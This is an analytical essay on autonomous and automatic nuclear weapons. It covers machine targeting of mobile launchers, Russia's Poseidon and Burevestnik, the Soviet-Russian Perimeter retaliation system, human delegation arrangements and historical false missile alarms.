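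The third step is to decide whether the object qualifies for attack. A rule might require a score above 95 percent and a position inside a permitted area. Raising the required score prevents some wrong attacks but lets more real launchers escape. Even a high score would not establish what kind of warhead a missile carries. China's DF-26, for instance, can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and its launch truck looks the same on camera either way, so a weapon programmed to attack only nuclear launchers could not identify them by sight. If a weapon misclassified nuclear missiles as conventional and destroyed them during a conventional war, their owner might conclude that a disarming strike had begun.

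The same confusion affects supporting equipment. Avin and Amadae note that nuclear and conventional forces share satellites, intelligence systems and logistics, and that an attacker may not know a system has a nuclear role. A weapon programmed to destroy communications vehicles could cut a government's link to its nuclear forces without anyone intending it.

Finally, the aircraft releases the bomb. Until then, a human might still be able to recall the aircraft, but only over a working radio link, so the designers have to decide in advance what it should do if the link fails. An enemy can defeat an aircraft that turns back by jamming the link, but nobody can recall one that carries on, even if a ceasefire has begun or the warning behind its mission was false. A country worried about losing contact with its forces in a war would be tempted to let the aircraft carry on.

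### Arguments over nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles

A pilot on the ground could control a nuclear-armed drone, or the drone could fly to coordinates that planners had loaded. In either case, the drone would not choose its own target. Most of the published debate concerns these simpler arrangements. It treats missiles and torpedoes, which make a one-way trip, separately from aircraft or submarines that can patrol and return.

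The main attraction of an uncrewed aircraft is endurance. Horowitz and colleagues report that B-2 bomber crews had flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft had flown for 80. With refueling, engine lubricants and mechanical reliability would limit flight time, rather than pilot fatigue. A country that feared a surprise attack on its airfields could keep part of its force in the air for days, and could move it closer to an adversary as a warning during a crisis. Drones might also be cheap enough for a poorer nuclear state, although a cheap drone would be easier to shoot down. A ruler afraid of a coup might like them because automated forces need fewer people, so he could limit control to a few loyal officers.

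The objection to putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft is that no one is on board to physically control the weapon. Whether a patrolling aircraft starts a nuclear war depends on a radio link and the software on board. Designers can encrypt the link and program the aircraft to fly home if the link breaks, but these precautions sometimes fail. In 2011 the Iranian government recovered an American RQ-170 stealth drone that had come down in Iran, and it would have recovered any nuclear weapon on board as well.

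A hacker might also take control of the vehicle. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that crewed aircraft can be hacked too, but a crew can switch off a compromised system by hand. Removing the radio link would block one route for hackers, but it would also make recall impossible, and someone could still plant malicious software through the maintenance equipment on the ground. In the worst case, which Horowitz and colleagues consider less likely, a third party would hijack one state's weapon and use it on another, and the two states would go to war over an attack that neither had ordered.

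American officers have shown little enthusiasm for such weapons. The Air Force's new B-21 bomber can carry nuclear weapons and was reportedly designed to be able to fly without a crew. But in 2016 General Robin Rand, who then led the command responsible for the bombers, said he planned on a crew and added, "I like the man in the loop." In 2012, a Russian Air Force general said his country could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. Horowitz and colleagues expect states to accept more of these risks if they fear they could not otherwise retaliate. Russia developed its two unusual nuclear-powered weapons out of such a fear.

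### Poseidon

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, usually described as a giant torpedo. President Vladimir Putin presented it in March 2018 as an answer to American missile defenses, which can't stop a weapon that travels underwater. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) lists a length of 24 meters, a reported range of 10,000 kilometers and a maximum depth of 1,000 meters. Other reports put the length at about 20 meters and the top speed at 60 to 70 knots. At 70 knots (130 kilometers an hour), it would need more than three days to cover its full range.

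Russia tested Poseidon in late October 2025. Putin said that a submarine had launched it and that Poseidon's reactor had run for "a certain period of time". A week later he announced that Poseidon and the Burevestnik cruise missile were ready for deployment. But *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) found little independent evidence of either weapon's operational status.

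Other evidence from 2026 suggests that Poseidon is not yet in service. The *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine built to carry it in regular service, reportedly put to sea for the first time on August 17, 2026, six years after the navy was supposed to receive it. Nilsen bases this on Russian military blogs, since neither the shipyard nor state media had announced the voyage. In late October, *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, reported that Poseidon was still in tests, probably aboard an older submarine, the *Belgorod*, and that the navy was expected to receive the *Khabarovsk* within one or two years. The specialists *Izvestia* consulted expect the first Poseidons to go on duty by the end of the decade.

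Journalists often call Poseidon autonomous, and it does have to steer itself across an ocean without a crew. But a coastal city doesn't move, so the vehicle can follow a stored route to stored coordinates without recognizing anything. A Russian press report in 2016 suggested that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces on the way. H. I. Sutton, an analyst of naval technology, disputed this and expected its route planning to be simple, because simple software is more reliable. Even if the press report was right, evading those forces would change the vehicle's route but not its target.

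Ships would be a harder case because they move. Putin said in 2018 that Poseidon could also attack aircraft carrier groups, and the Russian analyst Dmitry Boltenkov repeated in October 2026 that it could strike formations of ships. A carrier moving at 30 knots can travel about 2,000 kilometers in a day and a half, so its coordinates at launch would soon be useless. Poseidon would have to be launched from nearby, receive new positions on the way or find the ships with its own sensors. It would choose its own target only if it searched an area and attacked whatever carrier group it found.

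Nobody outside Russia is known to have evidence that Poseidon can select its own targets. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was no such evidence, and neither Nilsen nor Cole reports any in 2026. This doesn't prove that Poseidon lacks the ability, because target selection would depend on software that outsiders can't inspect.

Boltenkov also suggested that a Poseidon could lie motionless in the ocean until a signal activated it, according to Lenta.ru's *Российский ядерный «Посейдон» подежурит где-то в океане* (2026). If officers send the signal, they have made the firing decision, however long the vehicle has waited. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that Poseidon would need more than a day and a half to reach New York, and two governments might agree to stop fighting in that time. A Poseidon that could not be recalled might then destroy a city after the war had ended, but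 the ability to receive a recall order would give an intruder a way into its systems.

### Burevestnik

Burevestnik is a cruise missile reportedly powered by a small nuclear reactor, which would let it fly low for thousands of kilometers and approach from directions that radars don't cover. Cole cites a Nuclear Threat Initiative count of at least 13 tests since 2016, with only two partial successes. An explosion connected with a test killed five people in 2019. A flight on October 21, 2025 appears to have been the missile's first successful long-endurance test.

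There are signs that Russia intends to deploy the Burevestnik. *Busting the Burevestnik* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2024) discusses satellite images of a probable launch site about 300 miles north of Moscow, next to a major nuclear storage facility. In August 2026, both of Russia's aircraft for tracking missile tests arrived on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, and an analyst told The Insider that this might mean Russia was preparing another test (*Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile*, 2026). Despite Putin's announcement, no public evidence confirms that the missile is on combat duty.

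Even less is known about Burevestnik's software than about Poseidon's. Cruise missiles have flown stored routes to stored targets since the Cold War, and nothing published suggests that Burevestnik is different. If it can stay in the air for many hours, it would have time to search for mobile launchers, but it would need sensors and recognition software that nobody has reported it carrying.

### Whether any state has such a weapon

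No state is publicly known to field a nuclear weapon that selects its own target, and none has announced a plan to build one. A secret program is possible, and it would be easier to hide than a new missile because a state could add the function by changing the software in an existing weapon.

Conventional weapons and nuclear delivery systems are nevertheless converging. Saalman groups China's CJ-10 cruise missile, which can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, with Chinese systems that have "autonomy and swarm" functions. Her summary does not explain which of the missile's functions are autonomous, and "autonomy" may mean only navigation. But if engineers developed target recognition for the conventional version of such a missile, they would have done much of the work for a nuclear version. Outsiders would find it very hard to verify a government's promise to keep the function out of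 the nuclear version.

### Why a wrong target matters more

Suppose recognition software mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher. If the weapon is a 250-kilogram bomb, the mistake kills the driver and perhaps some people nearby. The same mistake with a 100-kiloton nuclear warhead can kill everyone in a small town, and the wind may carry radioactive fallout into a neighboring state.

The government that suffers the attack also has to work out what it means. Its leaders may have minutes to decide whether more nuclear strikes are coming, whereas a misdirected conventional strike usually leaves time for an apology or an investigation. They also have no way to check a claim that the software misread a truck. Horowitz and colleagues note that a weapon could even hit a country that was not in the war. That country might have nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally.

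Commanders can also learn from mistakes made by conventional weapons. If a new drone attacks a tractor, they can ground the others and correct the fault. If a state sent out fifty nuclear weapons with the same software, they could repeat the same error many times before anyone understood the first one.

Some plans for nuclear war call for a limited strike that spares the adversary's cities and leadership, so that someone is left who can agree to stop. A single weapon that hit the wrong place could defeat the purpose of such a plan, although in an all-out exchange it would add little to the destruction.

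### Whether better recognition would remove the objection

A defender of machine targeting can point to the Scud hunt, in which trained pilots bombed decoys and tanker trucks throughout the war and reported them as launchers. Recognition software doesn't get tired or frightened, and it has improved greatly since 2019 and 2020, when much of the skeptical literature appeared. If a machine made fewer mistakes than a pilot, insisting on the pilot would lead to more strikes on the wrong target.

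This is a good reply to the claim that machines will never recognize a launcher reliably. In the earlier example with 40,000 ordinary vehicles, a tenfold improvement in the software would cut the wrong targets from 40 to four. But four mistaken nuclear strikes would still be a catastrophe, and engineers would have trouble showing that they had achieved even that rate, because they can test only against the decoys they know about and an enemy will keep its best ones hidden until a war.

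Some objections would remain even if the weapon recognized targets perfectly. An image of a DF-26 launcher does not show which warhead the missile carries or whether a ceasefire began an hour ago. Better recognition would make strikes on the wrong target less likely, but if a weapon could find mobile launchers, their owner would fear losing them. The owner would then have a reason to fire early in a crisis, or to let junior officers or machines order the launch.

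Software that recognizes targets well can still leave the decision to fire to a human. It can send an image of a launcher to an officer and wait for an answer, though the officer's approval may be an imperfect safeguard and the launcher may drive away in the meantime. Firing without approval is most useful when the weapon has lost contact with its commanders, but they then can't call off the attack if the war has ended.

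## Systems that would fire on their own at targets a human has chosen

Perimeter, a Soviet system that Russia still operates, is the known system that comes closest to firing automatically at targets humans have chosen. Western writers usually call it the "Dead Hand", a term for any system meant to ensure retaliation after an attack has killed a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Soviet planners began work on Perimeter in the 1970s because they feared that an American first strike would destroy Moscow before anyone there could order retaliation.

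Most writers use both "Perimeter" and "Dead Hand" for the whole arrangement, but Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, uses "Perimeter" only for a set of rockets that broadcast launch orders. In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), he describes the Dead Hand as a general approach to command, with many communication channels and several reserve command posts that could order retaliation if Moscow went silent.

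### How Perimeter was supposed to work

A launch through Perimeter would begin with a human decision to activate the system. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, the supreme commander would issue a "preliminary command" during a crisis or after satellites and radars had reported an attack. This command would connect the links that carry launch orders, and without it a launch order probably could not go out. The supreme commander could also authorize the command posts to retaliate without hearing from him again.

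Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. Former officials mention detectors for light, radiation, ground tremors and blast pressure. Podvig's blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), quotes notes by Gennady Khromov, a Soviet defense-industry official, who wrote that an order to retaliate could go out only after the first warheads had exploded. A leader who received a warning could therefore issue the preliminary command and wait, since a false alarm would produce no explosions. Other officials remembered plans to fire before any warheads had exploded, but firing that early would have required an order from a living leader.

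The system would also check its links to the leadership, Colonel Valery Yarynich told *Wired* in 2009. His job was to perfect the system, which West Hawaii Today (2012) calls troubled and "partially automatic." If a link to the General Staff still worked and somewhere between fifteen minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down, on the assumption that someone in Moscow could still give orders.

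If there had been explosions and every link had failed, the authority to launch would pass to officers on duty in a deep bunker, who had their own launch codes. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of the *Wired* account, one man in the bunker would have a launch button. Other writers say there would be three officers.

Command rockets would then take off, carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads, and broadcast the launch order over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in surviving silos would launch when they received the signal, without any action by their crews, and fly to the targets planners had assigned. Submarines and bombers could probably receive the order too.

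### Whether the officers had to act

Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the officers in the bunker had to do anything. Most of their testimony comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews by a Pentagon contractor. The National Security Archive made the collection public in 2009 in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

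Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, gave the clearest testimony for a fully automatic system. He told Hines in December 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would launch the command rockets, and that "there was no need for anyone to push a button". When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin said the system was normally off and leaders would switch it on only in a crisis. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who sat in on that interview, gave a similar account the next year.

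Two other officials contradicted him. Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chiefs of the General Staff on strategy, told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet Union had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it because it could start a nuclear war by accident. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told them that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors. His institute's director and the party secretary for military industry approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, turned it down. Surikov said Akhromeyev did so on the advice of Korobushin, the main witness for the automatic system.

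Surikov's account is the more persuasive of the two, because an engineer has little reason to invent the failure of his own design. An internal memorandum from 1985, the year Perimeter went on duty, also supports it. In it, the party official Oleg Belyakov complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" was getting too little attention. The leadership would have activated the system in a crisis and notified the adversary. Podvig published the passage on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), and concluded that the Soviet Union never built such a system. Belyakov is unlikely to have complained if Perimeter were already such a system, although his memorandum doesn't rule out a later change.

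Yarynich also said that people in the bunker made the final decision. He had worked on the system directly, and his account fits both Surikov's and the memorandum.

Part of the disagreement may come from the word "automatic", because a machine could replace people at two points in Perimeter. One was between the sensors and the command rockets, where the bunker officers sat. The other was between the command rockets and the silo missiles, where launch crews would normally turn keys. Nearly everyone agrees that the silo missiles could launch without their crews. A witness who said that nobody had to push a button might have meant only those crews, although Korobushin's description of the sensors suggests that he also meant the bunker officers.

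The evidence therefore favors the view that, at least in Soviet times, no missile would have launched unless officers acted. On that view, Perimeter delegated the firing decision to a few people in a bunker. In an ordinary launch, hundreds of crew members have to carry out the order and any of them might refuse, but Perimeter's silo missiles would have launched on the bunker's order with nobody else taking part.

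### Perimeter today

In September 2026 three news organizations reported that Russia had greatly expanded a bunker linked to the Dead Hand, and two of them, including Danwatch, presented this as a reactivation of the system. The bunker is a command post called Object 1335, deep inside a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on Russian military purchasing records. The armed forces' purchases for the bunker between 2018 and 2024 included more than 600 kilometers of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. In November 2020 Putin had told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today", according to The Moscow Times (2020). A Russian colonel wrote that the bunker went on combat duty in 2023 after years of trial operation, according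 to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026).

Podvig accepts that Russia carried out a major upgrade, but he says it was not a reactivation because the system had never been off. He cites a poster, found by one of the three organizations, on the history of the military unit at the bunker. Construction began in 1982, and he reads the poster as showing that the site has been operating for some time. He adds that the bunker is only one of several reserve command posts, some of them on aircraft.

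Viktor Khalin, a retired general who helped develop Perimeter and later worked on its modernization, wrote in a veterans' newspaper that Russia can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026), a commentary by an exiled opponent of the Kremlin, explains that a person makes the final decision to launch in the automated mode, but once leaders have activated the automatic mode, the launch can go ahead without a person making that decision.

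Podvig replies that the automatic mode is not entirely new, because the capability existed in the 1980s, though the Soviet Union did not operate the system that way. His position has changed since 2006, when he wrote that Perimeter had no automatic response. Khalin is well placed to know what the equipment can do, but he was praising a project he had helped to lead. He was also describing a technical capability, and no public evidence shows that Russia's leaders have decided to use the automatic mode or under what circumstances they would.

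No public evidence suggests that Perimeter uses machine learning either. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a 2026 study of Russian military command in general, finds that AI is meant to inform commanders, who keep formal authority over decisions. Perimeter's reported conditions are simple enough for 1980s electronics to check, so a state could build a fully automatic version without AI.

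### What a fully automatic trigger would look like

In a fully automatic version, the signal that now tells the bunker officers they may launch would go straight to the command rockets. The trigger would be a short set of conditions:

- the leadership has activated the system, **and**
- sensors have registered nuclear explosions on national territory, **and**
- every link to the leadership has been silent for a set time.

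Perimeter's designers at first considered requiring fewer conditions for launch. The leader would activate the system after the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a certain period. A leader who learned that the warning was false could cancel the launch. But if a cut cable or a dead transmitter blocked the stop order, the system would have started a nuclear war over a false alarm. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reports that the Soviet Union dropped this plan because it might have been impossible to stop the process.

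The value of the last human step is debatable. Podvig asks whether it matters if an officer deep in a mountain sees a red light and turns a key, or if the signal goes directly to the key's circuit. He worries more about automating the earlier step, when people assess the warning data and issue the preliminary command. If officers always turn the key when the light comes on, he is right that removing them changes nothing.

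But people do not always follow the procedure. Podvig himself cites a case from Yarynich's book in which the missile forces' command center sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness, and the others recognized the error. Those officers were working in peacetime, when an order to prepare for nuclear war was obviously strange. Officers in a sealed bunker who had just lost contact with Moscow would have far less reason to doubt the signal, and they would have nobody to call about it. They could still notice something that the designers had not included in the system's conditions, such as a foreign radio station reporting an accident.

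### Adding conditions

If a system fires only when all of its conditions are met, each added condition makes a mistaken launch less likely, because more things have to go wrong at once. It also makes the system more likely to fail to retaliate after a real attack, because the launch is blocked if the system wrongly registers even one condition as unmet.

Invented numbers can illustrate the size of both effects. Suppose leaders have activated the system in a crisis. If there is no nuclear attack, each of the other conditions has a 1 percent chance of being wrongly satisfied. If an attack kills the leadership, each has a 95 percent chance of being correctly satisfied. Assume also that the errors are independent, so one error doesn't make another more likely. The chance of a mistaken launch is then the 1 percent chances multiplied together, and the chance that every condition works in a real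 attack is the 95 percent chances multiplied together.

| Conditions required after activation | Mistaken launch if there is no nuclear attack | Failure to retaliate after a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions | 1 in 100 | 5% |
| Explosions and lost links | 1 in 10,000 | About 10% |
| Explosions, lost links and a radar warning | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 14% |

A real attack could fail to satisfy a condition in several ways. The first warheads might destroy the sensors, or cruise missiles might fly in below the radar. One telephone line to the General Staff might survive with nobody alive at the other end, and the system would wait for orders that never came. An enemy who knew the conditions might leave a line intact on purpose.

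The system must also be activated before it can launch, so if the leadership dies in a surprise attack before switching it on, nothing launches. A government could close this gap by leaving the system on permanently, but then only the remaining conditions would prevent a mistaken launch during an earthquake or power failure.

Engineers can reduce the trade-off where several sensors measure the same thing. With three explosion detectors, they could require any two to agree. Under the same assumptions, the detectors together would give a false report about once in 3,400 crises and miss an attack less than 1 percent of the time, which is better on both counts than a single detector. This works only for sensors that can substitute for one another, so engineers couldn't use a report of explosions in place of a check that the leadership is gone.

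The one-in-a-million figure in the table also depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which would probably fail in a war. In a conventional war, for example, frightened leaders might activate the system, and an enemy might fire non-nuclear ballistic missiles at the capital. The radars would correctly report incoming missiles, and the explosions might cut the links to the leadership. Three of the four conditions would then hold without any equipment having failed, and only the explosion sensors' ability to tell large conventional blasts from nuclear ones would prevent a nuclear launch.

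The added conditions give almost no protection in such a war, when they are needed most. If those sensors have a 1 percent error rate, the chance of a mistaken launch is 1 in 100. If one crisis in ten leads to a strike of this kind, the overall chance is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the figure in the table.

Other causes can satisfy several conditions together. If one of the country's own warheads exploded by accident near its command center, it would produce light, radiation and tremors and destroy the communication links. Combining light, blast and radiation detectors protects well against one of them breaking, but all three would correctly detect this explosion even though it was not an attack. Also requiring radar to track incoming missiles would help, since there would be none. A programming error in the computer that combines the signals could bypass every condition at once.

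Errors that occur together, however, lower the chance that the system fails to retaliate. If the three conditions in the table's last row always failed together, the system would miss 5 percent of real attacks instead of 14 percent. A designer who tested only whether the system fires when it should could therefore find the shared weaknesses reassuring.

### Choosing a target and agreeing to fire

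Choosing the targets in advance does not keep a human in control of the decision to fire, though a defender of automatic firing could say it does. The planners who listed a silo years earlier did not decide to attack it, and they can't judge whether an attack is under way when the system fires.

These systems also can't identify the attacker, because seismic and light sensors can show that a warhead exploded in a particular region but not which country launched it. If the stored targets are in the United States and another country launched the warhead, the system would strike a country that had not attacked. If humans stored several target lists, the machine would have to pick one, so humans would no longer be choosing the target.

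The leader who activates the system comes closer to agreeing to a launch. This person knows there is a crisis, probably knows who the adversary is, and has accepted that missiles will launch if certain things happen. It is fair to call this conditional consent, but the leader gives it before those things happen, and a war can change a great deal in a few hours.

Suppose a president activates an automatic launch system during a conventional war, and an enemy strike then destroys the main communications center. The two governments agree on a ceasefire through a neutral embassy, but an hour later a damaged nuclear warhead explodes at an air base. The system launches the missiles because it is on, a nuclear explosion has occurred and its communication links are down. An officer with a shortwave radio might have heard about the ceasefire. The ceasefire would affect the system only if someone had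 foreseen the situation and built a reliable way to report it.

Someone also has to judge whether retaliation still serves a purpose. The threat to retaliate is meant to prevent an attack, and once a massive attack has happened, the threat has failed. A surviving leader might still order a strike to destroy weapons the enemy has yet to fire or to force an end to the war. Or the leader might decide that killing millions of people in the other country would no longer help anyone. A machine that launches whenever fixed conditions are met removes this choice. Supporters of automatic retaliation see that as an advantage, because an enemy who expects a leader to decide against retaliating may be less afraid to attack.

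### Letters of last resort and predelegation

Before anyone proposed an automatic trigger, governments had planned for their leaders being killed or out of contact, usually by giving instructions to people. Comparing these arrangements with an automatic system helps separate the effect of using a machine from the effect of deciding in advance.

A new British prime minister writes the same letter by hand to the captain of each of the country's four missile submarines. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unread when the prime minister leaves office. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, placing the submarine under an ally's command and leaving the choice to the captain. Before opening the letter, the captain has to establish that Britain's government no longer exists. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of the checks is whether BBC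 Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

The United States has used predelegation, in which a president authorizes commanders ahead of time to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Declassified documents show that in the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave certain senior commanders this authority in case an attack was under way and they could not reach him in time. It stayed in force under the next two presidents. Whether any commander has such authority today is not public.

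The United States also had command rockets, called the Emergency Rocket Communications System, from the 1960s until 1991. Hines and colleagues record that when Danilevich compared them to the Soviet ones, his American interviewer remarked that someone had to push a button to launch the American rocket, and Danilevich agreed.

| Arrangement | What the leader settles in advance | Who judges whether an attack has happened | What happens if nobody acts |
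|---|---|---|---|
| Letters of last resort | Whether to retaliate, or who will choose | The submarine captain | No launch |
| Predelegation | When commanders may use nuclear weapons | The commander | No launch |
| Perimeter with officers in the bunker | Permission to retaliate under set conditions | Sensors, then the officers | No launch |
| Fully automatic trigger | The conditions themselves | Sensors and software | The missiles launch |

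In all four arrangements, a leader decides something before the attack, without knowing the circumstances. A prime minister's letter may be years old when a captain opens it, so it can be more out of date than an automatic system that a president activated that morning. The objection that the decision comes too early therefore also applies to human delegation. With an automatic system, however, nobody has to look at the situation afterward and agree that the instructions still fit.

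Delegating to people is also dangerous. A commander with predelegated authority might misread a crisis or panic, and the risk of a wrongful launch grows with the number of people who can order one. Each British submarine crew can reportedly fire its missiles without a code from London. An automatic trigger would remove the risk that an officer fires in anger or as part of a coup, though someone could still tamper with its sensors or software. It would also carry out a retaliation that a captain might refuse, which matters to a government that doubts its officers.

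A British captain also has much more time than a bunker officer. Because an enemy probably cannot find the submarine, the captain can spend days listening for signs of a surviving government before opening the letter. Perimeter's officers would have to act while some silos and command rockets remained intact, perhaps within minutes. Part of the difference in safety therefore comes from the type of weapon. An automatic trigger on a hidden submarine could also wait for days, which would make it less likely to fire by mistake than one in a missile field under attack. After that wait, however, it would fire if its stored conditions were met, while a captain could still decide not to.

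## What false alarms do to automatic firing

A machine that fires on warning needs only one convincing false alarm to start a nuclear war. The known false alarms matter mainly for systems that would act on warning data alone, because Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions and would not have fired in any of them.

Warning centers deal with doubtful signals all the time. Around 1980, American duty officers discussed them by telephone in a "missile display conference". If a signal looked like a possible threat, more senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference". The president would join only at the next stage, a "missile attack conference". *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the system, records 3,703 routine display conferences from January 1979 through June 1980, and another 147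 about signals of a possible threat to North America. It also records four threat assessment conferences, prompted by a rocket body falling out of orbit, a Soviet training launch and two failures inside the warning system. Officers had never held a missile attack conference.

### November 1979: a test that looked like an attack

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive. The same data appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. The data came from a test scenario that had got into the live warning display. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the scenario had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and missile silos.

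Officers checked the display against the sensors, and Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, described the result to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars and satellites were working normally and had detected none. Officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, noticed the inconsistencies within a minute. By Brown's account, the threat assessment conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment eight minutes after the data appeared.

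By then at least ten fighters had taken off, and crews in the underground launch centers had received a preliminary warning, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had a strong reason to reassure Carter, but he also had the records. Launch crews could also have received a warning without changing their alert level.

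NORAD never established the exact cause. After four months of tests, its commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brown had already told Carter that new rules on connecting test computers had made a repeat impossible. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data entered the system as real twice more, on consecutive days in March 1980. In one case software matched a simulated target to a real one, and in the other an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Officers supervising the tests caught both errors at once.

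### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early hours of June 3, 1980, a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. The timings below come from *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), which is another of Brown's memoranda to Carter, and *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023).

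| Time after the first false reading | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 200 seconds later |
| About 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 24 minutes | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
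| 32 minutes | The conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

At one point a screen showed 220 missiles that had already landed. Hart and Goldwater found that staff at all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts' screens showed different attacks. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false missiles, but NORAD staff could not see what was being sent to everyone else.

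The alert nevertheless lasted half an hour. Hart and Goldwater say the threat assessment conference was called to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers that explanation too generous, because officers could have ended the alert much earlier. Calling the conference also triggered precautions, including the takeoff of an airborne command post in the Pacific after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

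Three days later the fault returned while NORAD was running the same equipment to find it. A program that engineers had installed to catch the error did not identify it immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. SAC took 17 minutes to end that alert. An earlier burst, on May 28, had lasted six seconds and showed 2,020 missiles at one command post and 9,000 at another. Podvig notes that random 2s don't explain the 9,000.

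### September 1983: sunlight and a satellite

In the early hours of September 26, 1983, a computer at the command center for Soviet warning satellites, outside Moscow, reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported more launches and classified them as an attack. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) gives the total as five. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. They could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm the launches.

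Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported that the alarm was false. He later said he doubted it because visual confirmation was missing, a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year, an American attack would involve more than a handful of missiles, and the satellite system had been in service for less than a year and was known for false alarms. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

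According to Cunliffe (2022), the missiles would have landed in 25 minutes. It is uncertain how much of that time Petrov used, because most of what is known about Soviet false alarms comes from interviews and memoirs rather than logs.

A less famous Soviet alarm may have lasted longer. In January 1978 the commander of a radar station in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, and told nobody at headquarters. A warning of a simulated Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff. According to Podvig, officers called off the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

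### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June 1980 alarms had "in no way" brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data and many steps remained before any launch. But Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the alarms "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified four years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

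One story suggests that a false alarm almost reached President Carter. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes former defense secretary Robert Gates. In his account, a call woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a report of about 250 Soviet missiles, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when he heard that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive placed the call in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. The later date fits a night call better, because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. If Kimball is right, officers had already decided that the data were false when Brzezinski was preparing to wake the president.

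Analysts disagree about what Soviet leaders would have done in 1983 if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, thought they would have decided to retaliate, according to the encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov*. Podvig considers a catastrophe "extremely unlikely". Several higher command centers still had to assess the alarm, and he thinks the leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command and waited for explosions, as Soviet procedure required. Podvig's case is better documented, but it assumes that frightened leaders would have followed the procedure.

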